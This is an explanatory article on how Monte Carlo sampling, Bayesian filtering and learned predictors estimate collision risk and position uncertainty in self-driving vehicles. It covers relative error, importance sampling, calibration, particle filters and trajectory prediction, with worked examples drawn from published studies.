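# Monte Carlo methods and probabilistic reasoning in self-driving vehicles, and the safety claims that rest on them

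## What the vehicle must decide, and what sampling adds

Monte Carlo methods estimate a quantity, usually a probability or an expected value, by drawing random samples and averaging over them. They are useful when the quantity is too complicated to compute exactly. Self-driving cars and drones draw samples many times a second as they move to estimate where they are, what the people around them will do next and which manoeuvre is best. Developers also run the same software through large numbers of simulated trips to estimate how often it will crash. Public claims about the safety of these vehicles rest partly on such simulations and partly on the miles the vehicles have driven.

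### A merge beside another driver

Suppose a self-driving car has to join a motorway and will reach the end of the slip road in four seconds. In the lane it must enter, another car is a few metres behind and moving at about the same speed. The other driver may slow down and leave a gap, or speed up and close it.

Engineers usually divide the software that handles this into four stages. *Perception* uses readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) to work out where the car is and what surrounds it. The readings are noisy and other vehicles block part of the view, so a careful system keeps a *belief*, a probability distribution over the true state of the scene given the observations so far. For example, the other car is probably six metres back but could be five or seven, and there may be an undetected motorcycle behind it. *Prediction* projects this belief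 a few seconds ahead. *Planning* compares the manoeuvres open to the car, such as merging ahead, dropping behind or braking to wait. *Control* turns the chosen path into steering and braking commands. The cycle then repeats with fresh readings, so the car drives only the start of each plan before a new one replaces it. Researchers model decisions like these, where the true state is partly hidden, as partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs).

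The benefit of sampling is easiest to see in prediction. If the other driver brakes in half of the possible futures and accelerates in the other half, she holds her speed in the average future, which she does in neither case. A plan based on that average aims for a gap of the wrong size whether she brakes or accelerates. A computer can instead sample a few hundred futures, which will include both outcomes, and check each candidate plan against all of them. Each simulated continuation of the scene, from a given state to a time limit, is called a *rollout*.

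*Monte Carlo Road Safety Reasoning* (Broadhurst, Baker and Kanade, 2005) was an early proposal to treat road danger this way. It sampled possible future paths for every car in the scene and assessed the danger from those, either to control the car or to warn its driver. Previous approaches looked for configurations of vehicles already known to be dangerous. A later catalogue entry, Criticality Metrics' *Collision Probability via Monte Carlo (P-MC)*, lists what the method uses: a map that separates drivable from non-drivable ground, a position and velocity for each object, and an equation that turns control inputs into motion.

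### Randomness and ignorance

Some of the uncertainty in the merge comes from missing information. The other driver may already have made up her mind. Another second of watching would help the car predict what she will do, and so might edging towards the lane to see how she reacts. The rest is randomness in the world, such as a tyre that may burst two seconds from now without any sign the car can currently observe. How much of the uncertainty is of each kind depends on the sensors and the model, since a camera that could read the driver's gaze would make some of her apparently random behaviour predictable.

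A single probability of yielding doesn't show whether drivers have fixed habits or decide afresh at each encounter. Suppose half of all drivers always yield and half never do. The car's chance of getting a gap at the first attempt is one half, the same as if every driver tossed a coin at each encounter. After one refusal, the car should expect the same driver to refuse again if habits are fixed, but if drivers toss coins, the chance is still one half.

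Simulation studies also mix ignorance with chance. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, tested driving software among five simulated cars on a two-kilometre stretch of Californian highway. For each run, they drew 404 parameters of a model of human driving from a distribution that reflected how much several separately trained models disagreed. They then let the simulated drivers act at random within that model. The spread in the parameters represents, at least partly, ignorance about how people drive, while the random behaviour represents chance. The resulting probability averages over both. If all the trained models err in the same direction, averaging cannot cancel the error because every run shares it.

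### The Monte Carlo estimate and its relative error

Let f(x) equal 1 if rollout x ends in a collision and 0 if it does not. The collision probability p is then the expected value of f. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, give its Monte Carlo estimate, which is just the fraction of N sampled rollouts that end badly:

p̂ = [f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(x_N)] / N

How far off is this likely to be? The derivation is short, and Laub, in *Rare-event simulation*, sets it out. Each f(xᵢ) has variance p(1 − p). If the samples are independent, the variances add, so the number of collisions has variance Np(1 − p), and dividing that number by N leaves an estimate with variance p(1 − p)/N. Its standard deviation is the square root of this. Dividing once more by p expresses the error as a share of the quantity sought:

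relative error = √[(1 − p) / (Np)]

The product Np is the expected number of collisions in the sample. When collisions are rare, the relative error is therefore about one over the square root of the number of collisions, no matter how many runs end without one.

If the probability p of a collision in a rollout is one in a thousand, 100,000 rollouts should produce about 100 collisions, and the relative error of the estimate is 10%. If p is one in a hundred million, the same number of rollouts produces on average a thousandth of a collision. The relative error is then more than 3,000%, and the estimate is exactly zero in 999 cases out of 1,000. Reducing the error to 10% would take ten billion rollouts, or about 317 years on a single processor at one second per rollout.

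Published results follow the formula closely. O'Kelly and colleagues counted runs in which the time left before a collision fell below 0.14 seconds. From 1.3 million plain Monte Carlo runs, they estimated 12.4 such events per million with a standard error of 25%, which matches the formula for about 16 events. From 100,000 runs, they estimated 20 per million with an error of 71%, which corresponds to two events. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) reports roughly 800 million runs of a simpler scene, two cars at an intersection. Over three weeks, these runs produced 5,020 failures, or about six per million, which gives a relative error near 1.4%. If the true rate had been one in a hundred million, the same three weeks would have produced about eight failures and an error of 35%.

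### Sampling the dangerous cases more often

*Importance sampling* gets more collisions out of the same number of runs. Call the distribution of traffic situations that a study assumes to hold on the road its *base distribution*, with density b. The engineer draws from another density q, under which danger is common, and multiplies each result by a weight that undoes the distortion:

E_b[f(X)] = E_q[w(X) f(X)], with w(x) = b(x)/q(x)

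The identity holds because averaging under q multiplies by q(x), which cancels the q(x) in the weight. Lecture notes in the University of Oxford's *Advanced Simulation Methods* (2016) state that the identity requires q to give some probability to everything that b allows. If the engineer chooses a q that leaves out a kind of situation, reweighting the samples cannot correct for the omission.

In the merge described earlier, suppose one driver in 1,000 speeds up to close the gap and a fifth of those encounters end in a collision. If no other encounters do, the probability of a collision, p, is 0.0002.

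- Plain sampling, 1,000 runs: 1 closing driver and 0.2 collisions on average, for a relative error of 224%.
- Half the drivers close the gap, 1,000 runs: 100 collisions on average, each with weight 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0002, with a relative error of 9.5%.

The engineer had to know how often drivers close the gap, but not how often that leads to a collision. Real scenes have hundreds of variables instead of one, so a good sampling distribution q is hard to find and the gains are smaller. With 100,000 runs, O'Kelly and colleagues' importance sampler cut the standard error from 71% to 45% of the estimate.

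### Error that more samples cannot remove

Everything so far concerns *sampling error*, the part of an estimate's error that shrinks as more samples come in. *Model error* is the part that would remain even with unlimited samples, because the model's distribution differs from the real one. Importance sampling does not reduce model error. The base distribution is in the numerator of every weight, so if it is wrong, the estimate converges faster to the wrong number. O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their probability is meaningful only to the extent that the base distribution can be estimated from data.

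Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, trained a neural network on recorded traffic to predict each car's acceleration a fifth of a second ahead, along with a standard deviation. They then compared the predictions with the real accelerations. The usual assumption is that the differences follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, which fits ordinary driving well but makes deviations beyond five standard deviations almost impossible. In the recordings, such deviations were on average about 70,000 times as frequent as the Gaussian implied.

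Simulated human drivers with Gaussian scatter covered 35.3 million miles without a crash. At the road rate the study uses for comparison, about two crashes per million miles, they should have had around 70. More simulated miles would only have given a more precise crash rate for unrealistically steady drivers. Replacing the Gaussian with a heavier-tailed distribution raised the simulated rate to 3.1 per million miles, which the study's test could not distinguish from the road figure. Because the road figure is one rounded number from other work, this match supports the order of magnitude more than the details of the model. The road figure is still precise enough to show that the Gaussian model was wrong.

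### Calibration

Comparing predicted probabilities with what happens can reveal model error. Probabilities are *calibrated* if they match observed frequencies. For example, when a planner estimates a 1% risk of collision, a collision should follow about 1% of the time.

In *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026) compared predicted risk with outcomes for a small wheeled robot in a simulated corridor full of pedestrians. They deliberately understated the uncertainty in the robot's position and in the pedestrians' predicted movements. In the densest crowd, the planner's average predicted risk was 0.09%, but the robot was within collision distance of someone in 4.82% of time steps, more than fifty times as often. The planner's arithmetic was correct throughout, but its inputs were overconfident. Because the distortion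 was artificial and the vehicle was not a car, the factor of fifty does not apply more widely.

A planner that always reported the long-run average risk would pass the calibration test but give no help in choosing between merging now and waiting. Serfling and colleagues therefore also computed the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a collision, 0 for none). This score improves when a planner tells risky moments from safe ones. Checking calibration directly is feasible for common risks but not for the rarest ones, because the relative-error formula implies that checking a stated risk of one in a hundred million to within 10% would require observing ten billion comparable moments.

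### Three probabilities of a crash

Writers on self-driving vehicle safety use "collision probability" and "crash rate" for three quantities that average over different things and have different units.

| Quantity | Fixed | Varies | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's collision probability | One candidate path and the current belief | Other road users' motion over the next few seconds | Per plan |
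| Simulated failure probability | The driving software | Whole scenarios from the base distribution | Per simulated run |
| Crash rate | The vehicles, the roads and the definition of a crash | Real traffic | Per mile |

The planner estimates the probability of a collision if the car follows a given path, which it may never drive. *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation through Gauss-Legendre Cubature and Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes* (2025) treats the car's own trajectory as fixed and the other vehicle's motion as a distribution. The collision probability is the total probability of the motions in which the two vehicles' outlines overlap before the time limit. Althoff and Mergel, in *Comparison of Markov Chain Abstraction and Monte Carlo Simulation*, describe its purpose as helping to decide whether to carry out the planned manoeuvre. The controller in *Dynamic Risk-Aware MPPI for Mobile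 Robots in Crowds* (2025) needs 8,000 such probabilities for one decision, because it evaluates 400 candidate paths at 20 time steps each.

These figures cannot be read as crash rates, because successive plans overlap and share most of their risk, and the car abandons a plan when the predicted danger begins to appear. The controllers that Serfling and colleagues tested replan 20 times a second. If each plan carried an independent 1% chance of a crash, a car replanning at that rate would crash every five seconds on average.

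Simulated failure probabilities are easier to misread because they look more like crash rates. O'Kelly and colleagues found 12.4 events per million runs on a road about 1.2 miles long, or about ten events per million miles. This rate can't be meaningfully compared with the human crash rate in Chen and colleagues, two per million miles, although it is five times as high. The simulated events include near misses, and they all come from one piece of highway, with starting positions and speeds that the researchers chose and learned models controlling the other cars. Turning a failure probability into a crash rate would require knowing how often real vehicles meet each kind of scenario and how real people behave in it.

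According to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), a simulator can reproduce everyday driving realistically and still get the frequency of dangerous events wrong, because the recordings it is based on contain so few of them. To correct this, the paper scales the probability of each type of human error until the simulated mix of crashes fits real crash statistics, assuming that crashes rise in proportion to errors. Because the fit for human drivers is built in, it cannot count as evidence for the simulator. The simulated crash rate for an automated car among those drivers is still a prediction, and only miles on real roads can test it.

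## Estimating the present situation with particle filters

A planner can only account for dangers that its belief includes. If the belief gives zero probability to a pedestrian behind a parked van, no sampled future will include one stepping out. The car updates its belief with Bayes' rule, which determines how much each new observation should raise or lower the probability of every possible state.

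### Bayes' rule and a hidden pedestrian

Let b(x) be the current probability that the scene is in state x, u the car's latest speed and steering command, and z the next sensor reading. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, set out the update in two steps:

prediction: b̄(x′) = Σₓ p(x′ | x, u) b(x)

correction: b′(x′) = η p(z | x′) b̄(x′)

The prediction carries the belief forward in time and spreads it out, because motion is uncertain. The correction multiplies the probability of each state x′ by its likelihood, p(z | x′), the probability of getting the reading z if the state were x′. The constant η makes the results add up to one.

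Suppose a car approaches a van parked outside a school, and a pedestrian stands hidden behind one such van in a hundred. The camera can see the road under the van. If someone is there, the software detects feet in 60% of frames. If nobody is there, it reports feet anyway in 2% of frames. One frame with feet in it raises the probability of a pedestrian from 1% to 23%:

0.01 × 0.6 / (0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.02) = 0.23

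One frame without feet lowers it to 0.41%. After eight such frames, about a quarter of a second at 30 frames a second, it is one in 130,000.

The last figure assumes that the camera's misses are independent from frame to frame. But a pedestrian standing behind a wheel stays invisible in all eight frames for the same reason. If that is why the camera misses people, eight frames give the car no more information than one, and the probability should stay at 0.41%, more than 500 times the last figure. In that case the likelihood model is wrong, and the car can't detect the error from the frames.

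### Monte Carlo localization

A computer can apply Bayes' rule exactly when there are two possible states, but a car's position and heading can take infinitely many values, so the computer has to approximate. It can divide the possibilities into a grid, but Gammelli and colleagues point out that one-metre cells and one-degree headings produce hundreds of thousands of combinations in a modest building. It can also use a Kalman filter, which represents the probabilities as a single bell curve. This needs little computation and works well when the car's location is roughly known, but it cannot represent two separate places that both fit the data.

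A particle filter stores the belief as a set of samples, or *particles*, each of which is one complete hypothesis about the state. Monte Carlo localization uses such a filter to find a vehicle's position and heading on a map. *Dynamic Lookahead Distance via Reinforcement Learning-Based Pure Pursuit for Autonomous Racing* (2026) describes one on a small racing car with a lidar. Each cycle has up to three steps:

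1. Predict: the filter moves every particle according to the commanded speed and steering. Random noise in the motion model spreads the particles out.
2. Weight: for each particle, the filter works out from the map what distances the lidar would measure from there. It then multiplies the particle's weight by the likelihood of the actual scan, wᵢ ← wᵢ p(z | xᵢ), and divides all the weights by their total.
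3. Resample: the filter draws a new set of the same size from the old one, choosing particles in proportion to their weights. Heavy particles appear several times, many light ones disappear, and all the weights become equal again.

For example, a lidar might measure 10.2 metres to a wall, with errors that are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. A particle with a predicted distance of 10.0 metres is two standard deviations off and one with 10.5 metres is three off, so the first gets about 12 times the weight of the second. If a second beam with an independent error shows the same discrepancies, the ratio rises to about 150. A full scan has many beams, so a few particles can quickly end up with nearly all the weight.

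The *effective sample size* measures how far this has gone:

N_eff = 1 / Σ wᵢ²

If 1,000 particles have equal weights, N_eff is 1,000. If ten of them share 90% of the weight and the other 990 share the rest, N_eff is about 12, and the filter uses most of its computation on particles that barely affect the estimate. The racing car's filter resamples only when N_eff is low. It then uses the weighted average of the particles as the car's position. This works when the particles form one cluster, but if half are in one street and half in the next, the average falls among the houses between the two streets.

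### How a filter loses a hypothesis

Suppose a car starts up in a multi-storey car park with two identical levels, and its filter places 500 particles on each. The lidar scans fit both levels equally well, so each level's probability should stay at one half. But a random resampling draw might leave 516 particles on the upper level and 484 on the lower, and the next draw starts from those numbers. If the filter resamples in every cycle, all 1,000 particles end up on one level after about 1,400 cycles on average, although no scan fit that level better. At ten cycles a second, that takes a little over two minutes. The racing car's filter avoids most of this drift by resampling less often and by drawing at evenly spaced intervals, which keeps each particle exactly once when all weights are equal.

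Unlikely hypotheses disappear much faster. The probability that N independent particles all miss a hypothesis of probability p is (1 − p)^N, which is 99% for 1,000 particles and a hypothesis with a probability of one in 100,000. The filter would need about 300,000 particles for a 95% chance that at least one represents that hypothesis. In the van example, a filter with 1,000 particles would start with about ten that include a pedestrian and would usually have none after eight empty frames.

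*Belief Embedding Tree Search* (Solinas, Haluška and colleagues, 2026) explains that the loss can be permanent because resampling never adds a state that the set did not already contain. If the pedestrian then steps into full view, Bayes' rule would raise the probability that she is there from one in 130,000 to near certainty, but the filter has no particle whose weight it could raise. The effective sample size does not reveal the loss, because it depends only on the weights of the particles that remain. In the car park, it could stay at 1,000 while all the particles on one of the two levels disappeared.

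About 1,000 particles are often enough to estimate a position and a heading, according to Gammelli and colleagues. But the number needed to keep the weights from concentrating on a few particles grows exponentially with the number of variables in the state, as Solinas and colleagues note. A single filter for the joint positions and speeds of twenty road users would therefore need too many particles to be practical.

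One remedy is to add a few random particles in every cycle, which also lets a robot recover after someone picks it up and moves it. Another is to apply importance sampling to the belief. The filter could reserve 100 of its 1,000 particles for a pedestrian behind the van and give each a weight of one in ten million, so that together they carry the correct probability of one in 100,000. It would have to resample this group separately, because ordinary resampling would almost always discard all of it. Both remedies work only if an engineer has thought of the hypothesis beforehand, since random particles that vary only the car's own position, for example, will never produce a pedestrian.

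### Uncertainty from neural networks

The detection rates in the van example were given. In a real car, a neural network finds the objects and draws a box around each one, with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Engineers have three common ways to get more information about uncertainty from the network.

Dropout sampling runs the network several times on the same input, switching off a different random selection of its internal units each time. It uses the spread of the answers as its measure of uncertainty. An ensemble compares several networks trained from different random starting points. *GroupEnsemble* (2026) tests such methods against each other on street scenes with added fog. In its version of an ensemble, five networks share a first stage to save computation. If that stage loses information, all five networks lack it and can agree on a wrong answer.

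The third way is to train the network to predict its own error variance σ² for each coordinate of a box. The training penalty is

½ [(error)²/σ² + log σ²]

The first term penalizes a small variance when the error is large, and the second penalizes a large variance. The average penalty is lowest when σ² equals the mean squared error, at least for data like the training data.

Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, tested all three on recorded city driving, using a camera detector and a lidar detector. They grouped detections by confidence score and measured the average gap between the stated confidence and the share of detections that were correct. On familiar data, both dropout sampling and an ensemble of six widened the gap. For the camera detector, it rose from 8.6 percentage points to 9.5 with dropout and 9.1 with the ensemble. For the lidar detector, it rose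 from 15.5 to 16.5 with dropout and 16.0 with the ensemble. This was partly because the researchers had to merge the boxes from repeated runs, which often combined small objects standing close together, such as traffic cones. The result is therefore stronger evidence against these methods in crowded scenes than against sampling in general.

Recalibration worked much better. It leaves the network unchanged and adjusts its scores afterwards, using a separate set of labelled examples. The researchers also tried a version that lowers confidence when an object looks unlike those in the training data. They then corrupted the camera images and lidar scans in ten ways, at three levels of severity.

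| Average confidence gap (percentage points) | Camera, familiar | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, familiar | Lidar, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Recalibrated for each object class | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| Recalibrated with a familiarity measure | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

Recalibration still helped on corrupted data, but the remaining gap was two to four times as large as on familiar data. The familiarity measure made only a small difference on corrupted data, but it cut the gap from 5.1 to 3.6 points when the researchers trained and calibrated the camera detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore.

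Predicted variances showed the same weakness. A 90% interval for an object's position should contain the true position 90% of the time. Averaged over all interval widths, the recalibrated lidar detector's actual coverage differed from its stated coverage by 1.5 percentage points on familiar data and 5.3 on corrupted data, not much better than the 6.4 without recalibration.

The first of the two measures counts only the boxes that the detector reported, and the second counts only those that matched a real object. A pedestrian whom the detector misses altogether has no confidence score or variance, so she affects neither measure. As with collision risks, calibration tests reveal little about the rarest errors. Later modules may also discard the detector's imperfect uncertainty estimates and pass on only the most likely boxes.

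### How aviation bounds position error

Aviation handles rare errors more strictly, although its method applies to a vehicle's own position and can't reveal that the vehicle has missed a pedestrian. An aircraft landing in cloud can't measure its true position error, so its navigation system has to show that a dangerous error is sufficiently unlikely.

The *alert limit* is the largest position error the operation can tolerate. *Integrity and Credibility in Navigation* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines *integrity risk* as the probability that the error exceeds this limit while the system indicates that it is usable and no effective warning arrives in time. To control that risk, the system continually computes a *protection level*, a distance that the error should exceed only with a very small, specified probability. If the protection level is larger than the alert limit, the crew must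 stop relying on the system.

*Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (Reid, Houts and colleagues, 2019) applies this approach to cars. The team, mostly at Ford, aimed for two fatal crashes per ten billion miles, which would match commercial aviation and make driving about a hundred times safer than it was in the United States. They assumed that one system failure in a hundred leads to a fatal crash, which allows two failures per hundred million miles. They assigned half of that allowance to the vehicle's hardware and half to the driving system, then gave localization a tenth of the driving system's share. Localization can therefore fail at most once per billion miles, or roughly once per hundred million hours.

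The one-in-a-hundred assumption comes from the ratio of fatal to police-reported crashes. Reid and colleagues expect it to be accurate only to within a factor of ten, so the target has the same uncertainty.

Lane and vehicle widths determine the alert limits. For passenger cars, Reid and colleagues allow a sideways error of 0.57 metres on freeways and 0.29 metres on local streets. The limit for a full instrument landing is five metres vertically, and telling which of two parallel tracks a train is on requires accuracy within 2.5 metres. Other forms of transport offer precedents for the proposed road failure rate, but not for such tight limits.

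They also require that 95% of sideways errors on freeways stay within 0.20 metres. The two freeway figures are consistent if errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, since 95% of errors then fall within 0.20 metres and only one in a hundred million exceeds 0.57. An afternoon's test drive can check the 0.20-metre figure, but the 0.57-metre figure depends on the shape of the distribution far beyond any error the drive will record.

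The standard protection against heavy tails is *overbounding*, in which engineers replace the error distribution with another, usually a wide bell curve, that gives at least as much probability to errors beyond any given distance. Suppose a car's sideways errors have a standard deviation of 5 centimetres in 999 position fixes out of 1,000 and 12 centimetres in the remaining one. The allowed risk is one in a hundred million per fix. A bell curve fitted to all the errors, without overbounding, gives a protection level of 0.287 metres, just within the 0.29-metre limit for local streets. But about 16 fixes in a million would be off by more than 0.29 metres, about 1,600 times the allowed risk.

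A bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 centimetres is a valid overbound and gives a protection level of 0.69 metres. This rightly keeps the car from relying on its position on local streets, but it also does so on freeways, where the true risk of a position error above 0.57 metres is only two in a billion. Yan and colleagues mention this problem in satellite positioning, where bell-curve overbounds on heavy-tailed errors inflate protection levels and make the system unavailable more often.

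The proof that an overbound is safe covers only the errors that engineers include in it. According to Yan and colleagues, engineers must also correctly specify the dependence between error sources, the possible faults and the probability of each fault. The time unit matters too. At ten fixes a second, an hour contains 36,000 fixes, so a risk of one in a hundred million per fix may be far too high for a target of one in a hundred million per hour. The excess depends on how long a bad error lasts.

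Demonstrating with 95% confidence that a system meets the road target would take about 300 million hours of driving without a failure, if driving were the only evidence. In 2019 Reid and colleagues reported that no single localization technology could meet their requirements in all weather, road and traffic conditions. Ford's research cars met many of these requirements by combining lidar, radar, cameras, satellite positioning and motion sensors, but the cost was still a problem for production.

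The body that sets mobile-network standards has since adopted an integrity framework for cellular positioning, according to the survey *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (2026). Such a framework gives engineers a common way to state a bound, but each system still needs evidence that its bound holds. *Beyond Dead Reckoning* (2026), a proposal for tracking vehicles through road tunnels with cameras and acoustic sensing along an optical fibre, leaves the exact computation of a protection level as an open requirement. It treats its own figure as a candidate bound until tests show how often the true error stays inside it, how often the system wrongly reports that it is safe, and how quickly it raises an alarm.

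## Predicting other road users by sampling their futures

A belief describes the present, so the car has to project it forward to plan the next few seconds. It can do this by sampling rollouts or by calculating on a grid. Althoff and Mergel compared the two approaches in 2011. They used the same models of how drivers accelerate and brake for both, so any difference in the results came from the method of calculation.

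### Markov chains and Monte Carlo simulation

Both methods assume that the other car follows a known lane. Its state is a position along the lane and a speed, and every half second it gets a new acceleration command, anywhere from full braking to full acceleration.

The Markov chain method divides the possible positions, speeds and commands into cells. Engineers simulate many short drives from each cell in advance and record how often they end in each of the other cells half a second later. These frequencies form a table Φ. On the road, the computer keeps the current probability of every cell in a list p and multiplies:

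p(next) = Φ p(now)

A second table handles changes of acceleration. Ten such steps give the probabilities five seconds ahead, without any random draws. The error arises because the method treats a car as equally likely to be anywhere in its cell, so each step spreads the probability a little further than real motion would.

The Monte Carlo method samples rollouts, each with a random starting position, speed and series of accelerations, and computes each one exactly, without cells.

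The first test concerned *occupancy*, the probability that the other car is in each segment of road at a given moment. Althoff and Mergel used ten million rollouts as a near-exact reference. The table shows the share of probability that each method put in the wrong segment, converted from their error measure.

| Grid | Monte Carlo, 10,000 rollouts | Markov chain | Markov chain computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
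| Coarse (5 m, 2 m/s) | 1.3% | 10.9% | 0.03 s |
| Fine (1.25 m, 0.5 m/s) | 2.7% | 1.4% | 0.42 s |

The rollouts took 0.58 seconds, so the Markov chain was faster and more accurate on the fine grid. Occupancy consists of many small probabilities, and the rollouts are divided among them. If 10,000 rollouts end in 50 segments, each segment gets about 200, which gives a relative error of about 7%. The Markov chain has no sampling error, and small cells limit how far it spreads the probability.

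Estimating collision risk takes few rollouts because it is a single number to which every rollout contributes. In the second test, the self-driving car travelled at 20 m/s behind a car doing 15 to 17 m/s, with 20 to 25 metres between their expected positions. As few as 100 rollouts, which took 0.07 seconds, gave an accurate collision probability. The fine Markov chain took at least 0.69 seconds and was less accurate. It was slower because it had to combine every pair of cells that the two cars might occupy, and less accurate because a metre of uncertainty within a cell can decide whether the cars touch.

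The scene suited sampling because the faster car could close most of the gap in five seconds and collisions were common. At a collision probability of 1%, 100 rollouts would contain only one collision on average, too few for a useful estimate.

Althoff and Mergel left the comparison with real drivers for later work, but they tried two models of acceleration. In the first, taken from earlier Monte Carlo studies, each half-second's command was almost independent of the last. The second linked successive commands, which fits the general observation that drivers change their acceleration slowly. The first model gave more probability to low speeds. Refining the grid or adding rollouts could not show which model was closer to real traffic.

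### What a learned predictor samples

Modern predictors learn behaviour from recordings. The Argoverse 2 dataset, for example, contains 250,000 traffic scenes of 11 seconds each. A neural network receives the first five seconds and a map, and predicts the other six. The type of network determines what counts as one sample.

A *multimodal* predictor outputs a fixed number of paths, often six, called *modes*, with a confidence score for each. Many predictors also put a bell curve around each path. Drawing a sample then means choosing a mode with probability proportional to its score and adding a random deviation from that mode's bell curve.

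An *autoregressive* predictor builds a path in short steps, much as a language model builds a sentence. At each step it assigns probabilities to a list of small movements, draws one and continues from there until it has a complete path, which is one sample.

A *diffusion* model starts with random noise and removes it in stages until a plausible set of paths remains. Different starting noise gives a different future. *Heteroscedastic Diffusion for Multi-Agent Trajectory Modeling* (2026) notes that there is no established way to rank these independently drawn futures, and adds a second network that estimates how likely each one is to be wrong. Without such a network, the model's probability for a manoeuvre has to be estimated from the share of samples that contain it.

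That share has a sampling error like any other Monte Carlo estimate. Suppose a car in the next lane has a 1% chance of cutting in, and the predictor has learned this correctly. The probability that 64 independent samples all miss the cut-in is

0.99⁶⁴ = 53%

If the planner draws 64 new samples in every cycle, it will find no cut-in in about half the cycles and estimate the probability at 1.6% or more in the other half. It would need 299 samples for a 95% chance of including at least one cut-in. Crowded roads make this worse. If each of 20 surrounding vehicles independently has a 1% chance of making an unexpected manoeuvre, at least one will do so in 18% of scenes. The chance that all 20 manoeuvres each appear in at least one of the 64 samples is about one in three million.

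A fixed set of six modes removes this randomness but may leave out a 1% manoeuvre. Even if the manoeuvre is included, later software may discard it. The planner in *Learning Online Belief Prediction for Efficient POMDP Planning in Autonomous Driving* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) calculates collision risk by adding up the probabilities of the predicted paths that would hit the car, excluding any path below a set probability. With a threshold of 2%, for instance, the 1% cut-in would add nothing to the calculated risk.

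### Joint and separate samples

Suppose two cars approach a crossing and either could go first. Each goes first in half of the possible futures and waits in the other half. If the computer samples the cars separately, both go in a quarter of the samples and collide, and both wait in another quarter. Each car's prediction is correct on its own, but combining them this way gives a 25% chance of a crash when the real chance may be almost zero. A joint sample draws one future for the whole scene, so one car goes and the other waits.

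Separate sampling can also underestimate risk. Suppose a lorry brakes hard in 10% of futures, and the car behind it swerves into the next lane in all of those futures and only those. A plan that fails only when both events occur has a 10% risk of failure, but sampling the two vehicles separately would give an estimate of 1%.

Konstantinidis, Dallari Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *From Marginal to Joint Predictions*, compared ways of predicting whole scenes on Argoverse 2. The simplest takes an unchanged predictor that forecasts each vehicle separately, then combines its paths, scoring each combination by multiplying the paths' confidences. Six paths for each of eight vehicles give about 1.7 million combinations, so the computer searches only the most promising. Multiplying the confidences treats the vehicles as independent, so if the paths' confidences are equal, a combination in which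 two cars both go gets the same score as one in which they take turns.

Other versions learned to output six complete scenes directly. A generative version drew a random code for each vehicle and turned all the codes into one scene, and did this six times.

| Method | Final position error, best of six scenes | Road users in predicted collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Separate paths, combined afterwards | 2.46 m | 0.94% |
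| Six joint scenes, best version | 2.20 m | 0.85% |
| Generative, version with lowest error | 2.01 m | 1.53% |

The generative model came closest to the recorded positions but predicted the most collisions. Konstantinidis and colleagues attribute the collisions to unrealistic combinations of the random codes. A planner using the model's predicted scenes might brake for crashes that real drivers would avoid.

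### Why distance scores do not test probabilities

The position error in the table is a *best-of-k* score. The predictor outputs k futures, and the score keeps only the one closest to what happened:

score = minⱼ distance(predicted end point j, actual end point)

This suits situations with several reasonable outcomes, because a predictor that offers both a left turn and a right turn is not penalized for the one the driver didn't take. But the formula does not include the confidence scores. Two predictors with the same paths would get the same score even if one gave the cut-in a probability of 1% and the other gave it 40%. The second predictor would make the planner brake for almost every car it passed.

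Leaving out a rare manoeuvre barely worsens the score either. If missing the cut-in adds three metres to the error and cut-ins happen 1% of the time, the average error rises by three centimetres, on top of the table's figure of about two metres.

The other k − 1 futures can be absurd without penalty. In one scene from Konstantinidis and colleagues, the six futures predicted by their best fixed-set model included two cars suddenly driving backwards, but not the left turn that one of the drivers made. That model's training had corrected only the closest of the six predictions each time. Their generative model gave more plausible and varied futures for the same scene, although a stronger training constraint made them nearly identical.

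Another remedy, used in *Data-Driven Trajectory Prediction via Probabilistic Modes and Constrained Optimization* (2026), is to require every predicted path to be a weighted average of the recorded paths used for training. This makes impossible movements less likely, but it also excludes a swerve sharper than any in the recordings.

In *Mode Collapse Happens*, Hugenholtz, Meszaros and colleagues (2025) tested directly for missing behaviours. For pairs of vehicles whose paths would cross or merge, they simulated whether each vehicle could still go first with comfortable acceleration and braking, then checked whether the predictions included both orders. AgentFormer, a 2021 model that outputs five joint futures, left out a feasible order in 69.8% of time steps. Its most likely future had the correct order in 74.0% of time steps, compared with 80.6% for a baseline that assumed both cars would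 hold their speed and direction.

These figures come from only 41 pairs of vehicles. Leaving out a feasible order isn't always an error, because that order may be very unlikely. Five futures are also too few for a busy scene. A comparison model that was given everyone's route still left out a feasible order in 18.6% of time steps. The clearest failures are two of the 41 pairs (4.9%), for which none of AgentFormer's futures had the correct order even just before the outcome became inevitable.

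### Learning and checking probabilities

Every recorded scene has only one outcome, even if several were possible. According to *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026), this makes calibrated probabilities hard to learn, and predictors often produce near-duplicate paths with nearly equal confidence scores. The paper's method generates paths one after another and trains the later ones to differ from futures already covered. This improves coverage, but the predictor can still assign the wrong probability to a distinct path.

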